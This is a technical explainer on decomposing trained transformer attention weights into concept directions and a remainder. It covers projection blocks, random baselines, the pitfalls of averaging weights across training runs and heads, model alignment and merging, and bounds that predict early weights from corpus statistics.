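# Decomposing trained transformer weights into concept directions and noise: method, tests and limits

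## Attention weights, concept directions and projections

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer learns by adjusting its weights, which are matrices of numbers that stay fixed after training. These numbers have no labels, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, look for ways to rewrite the matrices in terms a person can follow.

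One way to decompose a weight matrix starts from a set of concept directions, which are vectors in the model's internal space that each stand for one concept. The analyst writes the matrix as a sum of terms along these directions, plus a remainder that the terms do not cover. Each term has a coefficient that measures how strongly the matrix acts along its direction. Many papers call the remainder noise.

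A sum of this kind exists for every matrix and every choice of directions, including random ones, so its existence is not evidence about the model. Evidence comes from comparing the sizes of the terms with those that arbitrary directions would give, and from observing how the model's behaviour changes when terms are changed or removed.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back. Some layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the head in a form that makes its parts easy to separate.

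Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the position that receives information, and $x_j$ the residual stream at a position that might supply it. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues mostly used, these vectors have 768 entries, and each head works with vectors of 64 entries.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Queries and keys have 64 entries.
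2. It takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length, which gives the score $s_{ij} = k_j^\top q_i / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
3. It passes the scores for all available positions through the softmax function, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}$. The results are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, and averages the value vectors using the numbers $A_{ij}$.
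5. It multiplies that average by a matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to 768 entries, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Substituting step 1 into step 2 gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_j^\top \, W_K^\top W_Q \, x_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the attention scores only through their product $W_K^\top W_Q$, the query-key matrix. Elhage and colleagues write its transpose, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which contains the same numbers. Steps 4 and 5 combine in the same way, and the output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. So the query-key matrix determines the scores between any two token vectors, and the value-output product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies once it attends to a token. One can show that these roles are separate by running a model twice, recording every $A_{ij}$ on the first run and holding those values fixed on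 the second. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalization, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

The same model can be written with many different query and key matrices. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $\Lambda$, replacing $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$ changes the queries and keys but not what the model computes, because the two changes cancel in the product $W_K^\top \Lambda^{-1} \Lambda W_Q$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that angles and lengths among query vectors, or among key vectors, depend on how the parameters are written and are not properties of the model. Rotary position embeddings, a common device that rotates queries and keys by an amount depending on their position, restrict the allowed $\Lambda$ but do not remove the problem. The same kind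 of substitution works for $W_V$ and $W_O$. Claims about a trained language model are therefore better based on decompositions of the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ than on decompositions of the separate matrices.

With rotary embeddings, an attention head has a different query-key matrix for each distance between the query and key tokens. Most models also rescale the residual stream before using it as input to each layer, and the formula has to include that rescaling.

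### Weights are not attention patterns

The query-key matrix and the value-output product are parameters, which are the same for every prompt. The $A_{ij}$ are activations, which the head computes anew for each prompt, but the literature often calls them "attention weights" as well. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does so, although it is largely about the parameters. "Attention pattern" is the safer name for the $A_{ij}$ because it distinguishes findings about where a head attended on one prompt from findings about its matrices.

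In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write the residual stream at the query and key positions as a sum of known directions, a constant and an error term. They then multiply these sums out into terms that add up exactly to the attention score. But they caution that a score does not by itself explain why a head attended to a token, because positions compete in the softmax. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 produce the same attention pattern as 2, 1 and 0. Even a large term in the query-key matrix therefore has no effect on the pattern if it raises every score by the same amount.

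### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions stand for concepts became familiar through word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Researchers noticed in 2013 that adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In a transformer, the idea is that a residual stream vector is roughly a sum $a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$, where $v_1$ is the direction for the first concept and $a_1$ measures how strongly that concept is present.

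A single direction can represent some concepts but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment and the latitude of places among the concepts it can represent. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The result can also depend on how the analyst defines the concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers separated black stones from white ones with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but separated "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 percent accuracy.

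A model can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition. The concepts' directions are then only nearly at right angles, so one active concept looks like slight activity in others.

Near-right angles are weak evidence, however, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is an exact right angle. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, this fact weakened earlier claims that concepts which can vary independently have orthogonal directions because the model separates them.

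### Projection and the four blocks

To project a vector $x$ onto a direction $v$ is to keep the part of $x$ that lies along $v$ and drop the rest. The matrix that does this is the projector $v v^\top / \|v\|^2$. If the concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are orthogonal, their projectors add up to one matrix,

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\|v_i\|^2},$$

which keeps everything in the space they span. Now choose perpendicular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{d-k}$ of length one that fill the rest of the $d$-dimensional space, and let $R = \sum_w u_w u_w^\top$. Between them the two sets span the whole space, so $P + R = I$, the identity matrix. Bu and colleagues start from this identity when they derive the expected weights of a small transformer, meaning the mean over the randomness of training.

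Multiplying any square matrix $M$ of matching size by the identity on both sides changes nothing, and therefore

$$M = (P+R)\,M\,(P+R) = PMP + RMP + PMR + RMR.$$

If $M$ is a query-key matrix, the factor on the right acts on the query token and the factor on the left acts on the key token. $PMP$ links concepts in the query token to concepts in the key token (concept-to-concept). $RMP$ links concepts in the query token to leftover directions in the key token (concept-to-remainder), $PMR$ links leftover directions in the query token to concepts in the key token (remainder-to-concept), and $RMR$ links leftover directions in both tokens (remainder-to-remainder). The remainder of the matrix is everything outside $PMP$. The argument does not depend on any property of $M$ or on where the directions came from.

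A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the two concept directions be $v_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $v_2 = (1,-1,0)$, with $u = (0,0,1)$ left over, and let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three projectors are

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

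and they do sum to the identity. The coefficient for $v_1$ is $v_1^\top M v_1 / \|v_1\|^2 = 8/2 = 4$, and for $v_2$ it is $4/2 = 2$. The cross terms $v_1^\top M v_2$ and $v_2^\top M v_1$ happen to be zero, so the concept-to-concept block is exactly $4P_1 + 2P_2$. In terms of attention, if the vectors of a query token and a key token each contain $v_1$ once, the match adds 8 to their score before scaling, which is the coefficient 4 times the squared length of $v_1$. In most matrices the cross terms would not vanish, and the block would also contain links from one concept to another.

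The squared entries of $M$ add up to 27, and this total is split among the four blocks. The table compares this split with the one that results from arbitrarily choosing $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ as the concepts instead.

| Block | With $v_1$ and $v_2$ | With the arbitrary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-to-concept | 20 | 11 |
| Concept-to-remainder | 2 | 5 |
| Remainder-to-concept | 4 | 2 |
| Remainder-to-remainder | 1 | 9 |
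| Total | 27 | 27 |

Both splits are exact, but they put different shares of the matrix's size in the concept-to-concept block. For a matrix of independent random numbers from one normal distribution centred on zero, that share is $(k/d)^2$ on average, here 4/9 or 44 percent. The first choice of directions reaches 74 percent and the arbitrary one 41, although a three-by-three matrix is too small to show much. With 100 directions in 768 dimensions, the chance level is only 1.7 percent. A trained matrix usually concentrates its size in a few directions, so projecting that same matrix onto many random sets of directions gives a fairer baseline than a random matrix does.

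Skipping such comparisons has caused problems in related work on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders alongside controls, in which they kept the directions, or the rules for when a direction becomes active, at or near random values. The controls scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions of uneven frequency, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance.

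Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself and in many settings still got interpretability scores close to those of the trained one. One measure did distinguish them. In later layers, directions from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. Both studies decompose activations rather than weights, so they bear on weight decompositions only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because in either case a set of directions can fit well and look meaningful without being the set the model uses.

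An intervention with a random control gives better evidence. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. They found a five-dimensional subspace for category. Swapping the components of two items' key vectors in this subspace moved attention from one item to the other far more effectively than the same swap in a random five-dimensional subspace.

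The clean four-way split requires orthogonal directions, but directions in a real model often overlap. Lee and colleagues had this problem when they divided a head's query vector into a part for the order in which items appeared, a part for the items' identity, and a remainder. Where the order and identity subspaces overlap, the shared portion counts toward whichever one the analyst projects out first. The problem is worse in full superposition, because once the chosen directions span all 768 dimensions, the remainder is empty whatever the directions are and gives no information about the model. Overlap can also produce interference weights, which are large coefficients with no useful function.

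Whether two directions are perpendicular depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible matrix to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model. The matrix changes which directions are perpendicular unless it is a rotation or a reflection, with or without uniform rescaling.

### What "noise" refers to

The word "noise" refers to several things in this literature, and the paper by Bu and colleagues contains three of them. One is random variation in the data, which is present before training begins. Each artificial word vector in the paper is a sum of concept vectors plus a small random vector, which represents ambiguity in language or flaws in a model's representation.

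Training also adds randomness, because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, updates the weights using randomly drawn batches of examples. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different matrices. In theory, taking the expected weights removes this variation.

Bu and colleagues also use the term "concept irrelevant noise" for certain coefficients in the expected weights. Some belong to directions perpendicular to every concept, and others to concepts that are in the data but that the task does not use. Because these coefficients are part of the expected weights, averaging over the randomness of training does not remove them. In their simulation, the word vectors have 1,000 dimensions and the dictionary holds 104 concept vectors, four of which matter for the task. The label therefore covers 100 meaningful concept vectors as well as 896 directions with no meaning.

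The label does little harm in that model because its designers decided in advance which concepts the task would use. Nobody has a list of the concepts a trained language model uses, so the remainder there is whatever the analyst has not yet explained. In the Llama experiment, swapping the category subspace did not move all of the attention, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads also use features outside the subspace they had found.

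## Averaging over training runs, seeds and heads

Averaging several trained matrices keeps the part they share and shrinks the part in which they differ. This can make a decomposition look cleaner than it is in any single model. Suppose the query-key matrices from 16 training runs share the same concept-to-concept block, whose squared entries add up to 20, and the squared entries of each remainder add up to 80. Suppose the remainders are also unrelated from run to run. The concepts then account for 20 percent of each run's matrix. When the matrices are averaged, the remainders mostly cancel and their squared entries add up to only about 80/16 = 5, so the concepts account for 80 percent of the averaged matrix.

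An average discards different things depending on what it is taken over. The usual choices are the random order of the training data, the random starting weights (often called seeds), and the heads of one model.

### Training batches from one fixed start

Bu and colleagues derive expected weights by averaging over training batches only. Every run starts from the same attention matrices, $W_Q = W_K = \sigma_0 I$, where $\sigma_0$ is a small positive number. A batch may by chance contain prompts about only one concept, and averaging evens out such imbalances. This is partly why the expected $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have one coefficient per direction and no cross terms between concepts.

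A single run does have cross terms, so the result is informative about real runs only if they stay close to the mean. The argument that they stay close has five steps.

1. After each batch, take the expected final weights given the batches so far. Before training, this is the mean over all runs, and after the last batch it is the actual result $W$. The changes along the way, $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_T$, therefore add up to $W - \mathbb{E}[W]$. Each change has mean zero given the earlier batches, which makes the sequence a martingale difference sequence.
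2. To bound $D_t$, replace batch $t$ with another random batch and keep all the others. The two runs then differ by at most a multiple of the step size $\eta_t$. Each later step $s$ multiplies the gap by at most $1 - \eta_s\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights.
3. The step size decays as $\eta_t = 2/(\lambda(\gamma + t))$, where $\gamma$ is a large constant. With this schedule, the final gap is at most a constant divided by $\lambda(\gamma+T)$, whichever batch was replaced. Squaring these bounds and adding them up gives a total $c_T^2$ proportional to $1/(\lambda^2(\gamma+T))$.
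4. A standard tail bound then limits the chance that a run ends far from the mean:
$$\Pr\big[\|W - \mathbb{E}[W]\|_F \ge \epsilon\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2c_T^2}\right).$$
The distance here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.
5. After enough training, the model with the expected weights has zero test error, and so does every model within a radius $\nu$ of it. Setting $\epsilon = \nu$ shows that the chance of any test error falls exponentially with the number of steps.

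Regularisation draws the two runs in step 2 together, and the decaying step size limits the influence of each batch. The proof also needs the noise in the word vectors to be small, so that the concept vectors dominate the gradients.

Two parts of the proof are weaker than the rest. Bu and colleagues compute the expected weights by following the gradient at the mean weights, but the true mean changes with the mean of the gradients. The two can differ here because the gradient is not linear in the weights. Step 2 also relies on an inequality that holds for smooth convex losses to show that the gap shrinks. This transformer's loss is not convex in its weights, so training could push two nearby runs apart faster than regularisation pulls them together.

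Their simulation falls outside the theorem's conditions, so it does not settle the matter. With the simulation's settings, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.0001, and the simulation uses 0.01. The formula for $\nu$ gives a radius of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ if one allows a 5 percent chance of failure. The simulated model still learned the task, which suggests that training can succeed under broader conditions than the proof covers. How far separate runs end up from their mean is a different question, which one can answer for a given model by retraining it with the data in a different order.

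### Random starting weights

Changing the sign of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leaves their product, and so the model's output, unchanged. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the query-key matrix, the gradients are $W_K G$ for $W_Q$ and $W_Q G^\top$ for $W_K$, and both change sign when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do. A second run that starts with both matrices negated and sees the same batches therefore ends with the first run's final matrices negated.

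Most initialisation schemes draw weights from a distribution centred on zero, so a starting point and its negation are equally likely. The expected $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are therefore both zero, whatever the model has learned. Bu and colleagues avoid this because $\sigma_0$ is always positive in their model. If half of their runs started from $-\sigma_0 I$, every coefficient in the expected matrices would be zero.

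In the simplest case, a model ends training with $W_Q = W_K = M$ or $W_Q = W_K = -M$, with equal chance. The means of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both zero, but the query-key matrix is $M^\top M in every run, and so is its mean. In a finite sample where 12 of 20 runs end at $M$ and 8 at $-M$, the averaged $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both $0.2M$, and their product is only 4 percent of the true query-key matrix.

One should therefore multiply first and average afterwards. The two orders differ by a covariance term:

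$$\mathbb{E}[W_K^\top W_Q] = \mathbb{E}[W_K]^\top\,\mathbb{E}[W_Q] + \mathbb{E}\big[(W_K - \mathbb{E}[W_K])^\top (W_Q - \mathbb{E}[W_Q])\big].$$

In the sign-flip case, the covariance term is the whole matrix. Bu and colleagues compute attention scores from the product of the means, which omits this term. The omission causes little error if single runs stay close to the mean, because the term is then small, but it would cause a serious error for runs with different starting weights.

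The same problem comes up in model merging, where engineers combine several trained models into one without further training. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, consider two models that compute identical attention scores, except that the second has its query matrix multiplied by $c$ and its key matrix divided by $c$. Averaging the query and key matrices separately multiplies the scores by

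$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4}.$$

For $c = 10$ this factor is about 3, although the two models agree perfectly. The paper takes $c$ to be positive. For the sign flip, $c = -1$, the factor is zero.

Maurya and colleagues merge the products instead, which can produce a matrix of higher rank than any one head allows. A head with 64-entry queries has a query-key matrix of rank at most 64, but an average over ten models can reach rank 640. To build a working model, they approximate the merged matrix at a chosen rank, and found that a moderate increase over the original rank improved performance. Someone who only wants to read the weights can leave the average as it is, as long as they don't present it as a matrix that a single head could have.

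Merging the early layers also changes the inputs to later ones, so averaged matrices that are each accurate in isolation can still make a poor model when run together. Maurya and colleagues handle this by going through the model in order and fitting each merged part to the inputs it will receive in the merged model.

### Aligning independently trained models

Multiplying a head's matrices together before averaging removes the ambiguity inside the head. This is enough when all the models descend from one pretrained model and still share its coordinates. Models trained from different random starts don't share coordinates. Their residual streams can use different bases, and their heads and feed-forward hidden units can be in different orders. These differences change an entry-by-entry average even though they don't affect what each model computes. For example, if the third head in one run has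 the same function as the seventh in another, averaging the two third heads mixes unrelated functions. The same problem arises with hidden units.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the basis. Suppose two runs learn the same concept with coefficient 4, but the first stores it along $(1,0)$ and the second along $(0,1)$. Then

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

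The average acts equally on all directions, so the concept can no longer be seen in it. Rotating the second model into the first model's basis before averaging recovers the coefficient of 4.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe how to compute such an alignment. They first absorb the learned scaling of the normalization layers into the neighbouring matrices, since rotating the residual stream would otherwise change the model. They then find the single rotation or reflection that brings one model's weights along the residual stream closest to the other's. They match heads by comparing query-key products and value-output products and choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference. They match hidden units by their incoming and outgoing weights. In one variant, they also adjust the alignment by gradient descent to lower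 the loss of the blended model.

Researchers judge an alignment by its loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the two models' average loss along the straight line between their weights. Theus and colleagues found the first paths with little or no barrier between independently trained Vision Transformers, which classify images, and between GPT-2 language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to larger models and learned a transformation for both models instead of one. The table gives their results for one image model and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

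| Alignment before interpolation | ViT-Base | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Matching similar weights | 6.50 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned, one model (Theus and colleagues) | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned, both models (Li and Shen) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Matching similar weights barely helped, and it raised the barrier for the two larger Pythia models. Learned alignment removed most of the barrier. With it, the barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size.

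A low barrier is only indirect evidence that two models have their concept directions in the same place. The transformations leave each model's behaviour intact, so the low-loss path does connect models that behave like the originals. But the method chooses the transformations to keep the loss low along that path, and many details of the attention matrices may not affect that loss. When Li and Shen switched off the query-key transformations, the barrier for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model stayed at 0.18, whereas switching off the value-output transformations raised it to 0.37. A low barrier is therefore not proof that the query-key matrices are aligned. Fitting a flexible rotation will also produce some agreement between unrelated matrices, so a comparison should include a control in which one of the two models is untrained.

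It is often easier to average coefficients than matrices. If one model's residual stream is a rotated copy of another's, with rotation $G$, then the concept direction $v$ becomes $Gv$ and the query-key matrix $M$ becomes $GMG^\top$. The coefficient does not change, because

$$(Gv)^\top (GMG^\top)(Gv) = v^\top M v$$

and the length of $v$ stays the same. An analyst who finds the directions separately in each run, using the same labelled examples, can compare coefficients without aligning the residual streams. The heads still need matching.

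### Averaging over heads

The heads in one layer all read from the same residual stream, so their query-key matrices already share a basis, but averaging the matrices can cancel a concept's coefficients. For example, if one head has a coefficient of 4 for a concept direction of length one and a second head has a coefficient of −4, the average of their matrices has a coefficient of zero. This could wrongly suggest that the layer ignores the concept.

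Both heads depend on the concept. Suppose the query token and one of two key tokens contain it. The scaled score for that key token is 2 in the first head and −2 in the second, and the other key token scores 0 in both. The first head then puts 88 percent of its attention on the key token with the concept, and the second puts 12 percent there. If the first head adds a vector $u$ to the residual stream in proportion to this attention, and the second subtracts $u$ in the same way, together they add $0.76u$, which later layers can use as a signal that the concept is present. If both heads used the averaged matrix, each would attend equally to the two key tokens and their outputs would cancel.

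A plain average over heads also depends on how the computation is split among them, so it is not a property of the function the model computes. Theus and colleagues point out that one can replace a head with two heads that have the same query-key matrix and split the value-output matrix between them, without changing what the layer computes. Splitting the first head in the example this way moves the mean coefficient from 0 to $(4 + 4 - 4)/3 \approx 1.3$.

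A mean near zero can come from heads that do not respond to a concept or from heads that respond to it in opposite ways, and only the spread across heads distinguishes the two cases. For the same reason, head-averaged comparisons of Pythia's weights with corpus statistics can establish a tendency across heads, but finding no average effect does not rule out strong effects in individual heads.

### Recovering a direction in a single run

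For some simple models, theory describes the outcome of a single training run, with no average over runs. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) studies a single query vector $q$ of length one that learns to attend over a set of tokens. Some tokens are informative, containing a hidden direction $\xi$ with strength $\theta$ plus random noise, and the others are pure noise. The attention on token $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta q^\top x_i}$, where $\beta$ controls how sharply attention concentrates. Training adjusts $q$ to maximise the expected squared length of the attention-weighted average of the tokens, using a fresh set of tokens at every step.

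The noise has no preferred direction, so this objective depends on $q$ only through a single number, the dot product $q^\top\xi$. Truong then shows that the noisy updates follow a smooth path in the long run, and that this path can settle only at $\xi$ or $-\xi$. A single run therefore converges to one of them with probability one. The theorem assumes that the numbers of informative and noise tokens both grow without limit, that $\beta$ and $\theta$ stay bounded, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

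In 30 simulated runs, the absolute value of the final alignment averaged 0.9965, with a standard deviation of 0.0011 and a minimum of 0.9931. At that average, about 0.7 percent of the query's squared length lies outside the hidden direction. The alignment stayed close to one when Truong raised the number of noise tokens from 500 to 10,000 while keeping 500 informative tokens.

This result applies to individual runs, which is what an analyst with one trained model needs, but the setting is narrow. It has one query vector and one hidden direction, and the tokens serve as keys, so there are no matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to learn. The theorem also determines the direction only up to sign. If some runs ended at $\xi$ and others at $-\xi$, averaging the queries would cancel them, but averaging $qq^\top$ would not.

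Learning the right direction also does not guarantee that attention goes to the right tokens. Once $q$ equals $\xi$, and with many tokens of both kinds, the share of attention that falls on noise tokens is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\theta} R/N},$$

where $R$ is the number of informative tokens and $N$ the number of noise tokens. With $\beta\theta = 1$, 500 informative tokens and 10,000 noise tokens, the share is 88 percent. Truong proves that it vanishes only when informative tokens come to outnumber noise tokens by an ever larger factor.

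### Choosing an average and reporting the spread

The following procedure avoids the errors described above.

1. Decide what the claim is about. A claim about one trained model needs no average over runs. For a claim about the effect of data order, repeat the training from the same starting weights, and for a claim about the training method in general, vary the starting weights too.
2. Compute $W_K^\top W_Q$ for each head in each run before averaging anything. Do the same with $W_O W_V$.
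3. Match heads between runs by these products. Then either align the residual streams or compute coefficients along each run's own concept directions.
4. Calculate the share of the concept-to-concept block separately for each matrix, since averaging first makes the remainder look smaller.
5. For every averaged coefficient, report the standard deviation, the number of runs or heads, and how many of the individual values are positive and how many negative.
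6. For averaged matrices in a common basis, also report the squared size of the mean divided by the mean squared size, $\|\bar M\|_F^2 \,/\, \overline{\|M\|_F^2}$. This ratio is 1 if all the matrices are identical and about $1/n$ for $n$ unrelated matrices of similar size. In the example with two opposed heads it is 0.

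## Predicting the weights from corpus statistics

Truong and Bu et al. fix the concept directions in advance. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) instead derives the terms of the sum from how often words occur together in real text. It proves that early in training, each weight matrix is close to a fixed matrix of corpus statistics multiplied by a known coefficient.

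The proof assumes a simplified transformer with one head per attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Every word in the vocabulary has its own dimension in the residual stream, so each direction corresponds to one word and the directions are orthogonal. Each layer has a single query-key matrix $W$, with rows for query words and columns for key words. It also has a value matrix $V$, which replaces the product $W_O W_V$, and a learned score for each distance between query and key. After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into a score for each possible next word.

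### Bigrams, interchangeability and context

The bigram mapping $\bar B$ records which words tend to come directly after which:

$$\bar B_{ij} = p(i)\,p(j \mid i) - \frac{p(i)}{|\mathcal V|}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of word $i$ in the text, $p(j \mid i)$ is how often word $j$ comes right after it, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. An entry is positive when $j$ follows $i$ more often than it would if all next words were equally likely.

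Take the text "the cat ran the dog ran the", which has six pairs of neighbouring words. "Ran" is the first word in a third of the pairs, and "the" always follows it, so that entry is $1/3 - 1/12 = 6/24$. With rows and columns in the order the, cat, dog, ran, the whole matrix is

$$\bar B = \frac{1}{24}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 & 2 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 \\ 6 & -2 & -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

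The interchangeability mapping is $\Sigma = \bar B^\top \bar B$, which compares the columns of $\bar B$. Two words get a high entry if they tend to follow the same words. In the toy text, "cat" and "dog" both follow "the", and their entry is 10/576, the same as the entry for "cat" with itself. The entry for "cat" and "ran" is −6/576.

The context mapping $\bar\Phi$ uses all the text before each occurrence of a word. It takes the share of that text made up by each other word, averages these shares over positions, then centres the averages by subtracting a constant for each context word. For example, "ran" first occurs after "the cat", where "cat" makes up half of the context, and again after five words, where "cat" makes up a fifth. Averaging over the six positions gives $(1/2 + 1/5)/6 \approx 0.117$ before centring and 0.056 after.

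Im and colleagues computed the mappings for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The bigram mapping links "red" to "ball" and "truck", the interchangeability mapping links "happy" to "excited" but also to "sad", and the context mapping links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". They selected these examples from each word's 30 strongest associations, so the examples do not show how often the associations make sense.

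### Why the first steps have a closed form

Suppose all weights start at zero and training takes steps of size $\eta$ using the whole dataset each time. The matrices then start to change one after another.

1. At zero, the model gives every next word the same probability. The gradient for $W_U$ is the difference between this uniform guess and the word pairs in the text, so the first step sets $W_U = \eta \bar B$ exactly. The gradients for $V$ and $W$ both contain $W_U$ as a factor, so these matrices stay at zero.
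2. In the second step $W_U$ is no longer zero, and $V$ begins to change. Attention is still spread evenly over the preceding words, which is why the averages in $\bar\Phi$ appear. The result is $V \approx \eta^2\, \bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$.
3. The gradient for $W$ contains both $W_U$ and $V$ as factors, so $W$ begins to change only in the third step, to about $2\eta^4 \bar Q$, where $\bar Q$ is a matrix built from the three mappings.

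Later steps keep adding to the same matrices as long as the predictions stay close to uniform and the attention close to even. After $s$ steps, the corrections contain higher powers of $s\eta$ than the main ("leading") terms do, so the leading terms dominate while $s\eta$ is small.

The product $\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$ has a concrete meaning. When the model attends to "pond", the value matrix adds the words that usually come just before "fish" and other words found near ponds. The output matrix then converts them into a higher score for "fish".

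To build $\bar Q$, Im and colleagues use $\Sigma\bar\Phi$ to score how well each earlier word (the key) predicts the next word in the text. They centre the scores at each position and assign them to the current word (the query). They then average over the text to get one entry for each pair of query and key words. The entry is high if the key word helps to predict what follows the query word.

### The theorem and how long it holds

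The theorem bounds the distance between the true weights and these predictions after $s$ steps, for every layer $l$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\|W_U - s\eta \bar B\|_F &\le 3s^2\eta^2, \\
\Big\|V^{(l)} - \tbinom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top\Big\|_F &\le 12 s^3\eta^3, \\
\Big\|W^{(l)} - \big(3\tbinom{s}{4} + 2\tbinom{s}{3}\big)\eta^4 \bar Q\Big\|_F &\le 13 s^5\eta^5 T.
\end{aligned}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in each training sequence. The scores for distance follow the same pattern as $W$. The prediction is the same for all layers, so in this theory layers at first differ only through the error terms.

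The bounds hold for

$$s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T}, \frac{1}{12L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The formal version also requires at least 500 words in the vocabulary, sequences of at least 60 tokens and $L \le \sqrt T/4$. The model in the paper's main experiment has 3 layers and sequences of 200 tokens, which meets these requirements. The two terms in the minimum are then 0.044 and 0.028. With a step size of 0.005, the limit is 0.028/0.005 = 5.6, so the theorem covers five steps. With the larger step size of 0.05 that Im and colleagues also used, it covers none.

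Even within those five steps, the bounds differ greatly in how much they establish.

| Matrix | Coefficient of the predicted matrix at step 5 | Error bound at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.025 | 0.0019 |
| Value | 0.00025 | 0.00019 |
| Query-key | 0.000000022 | 0.000025 |

Comparing the columns requires multiplying each coefficient by the norm of its matrix. The norm of $\bar B$ is at most 1. It is 0.39 in the toy text and shrinks as a text spreads over more word pairs, so the output bound is looser than it looks. For the query-key matrix, the limits used in the proof imply that $\bar Q$ has a norm of at most 4. The permitted error is then at least 290 times as large as the prediction, so a query-key matrix of zeros would satisfy the bound.

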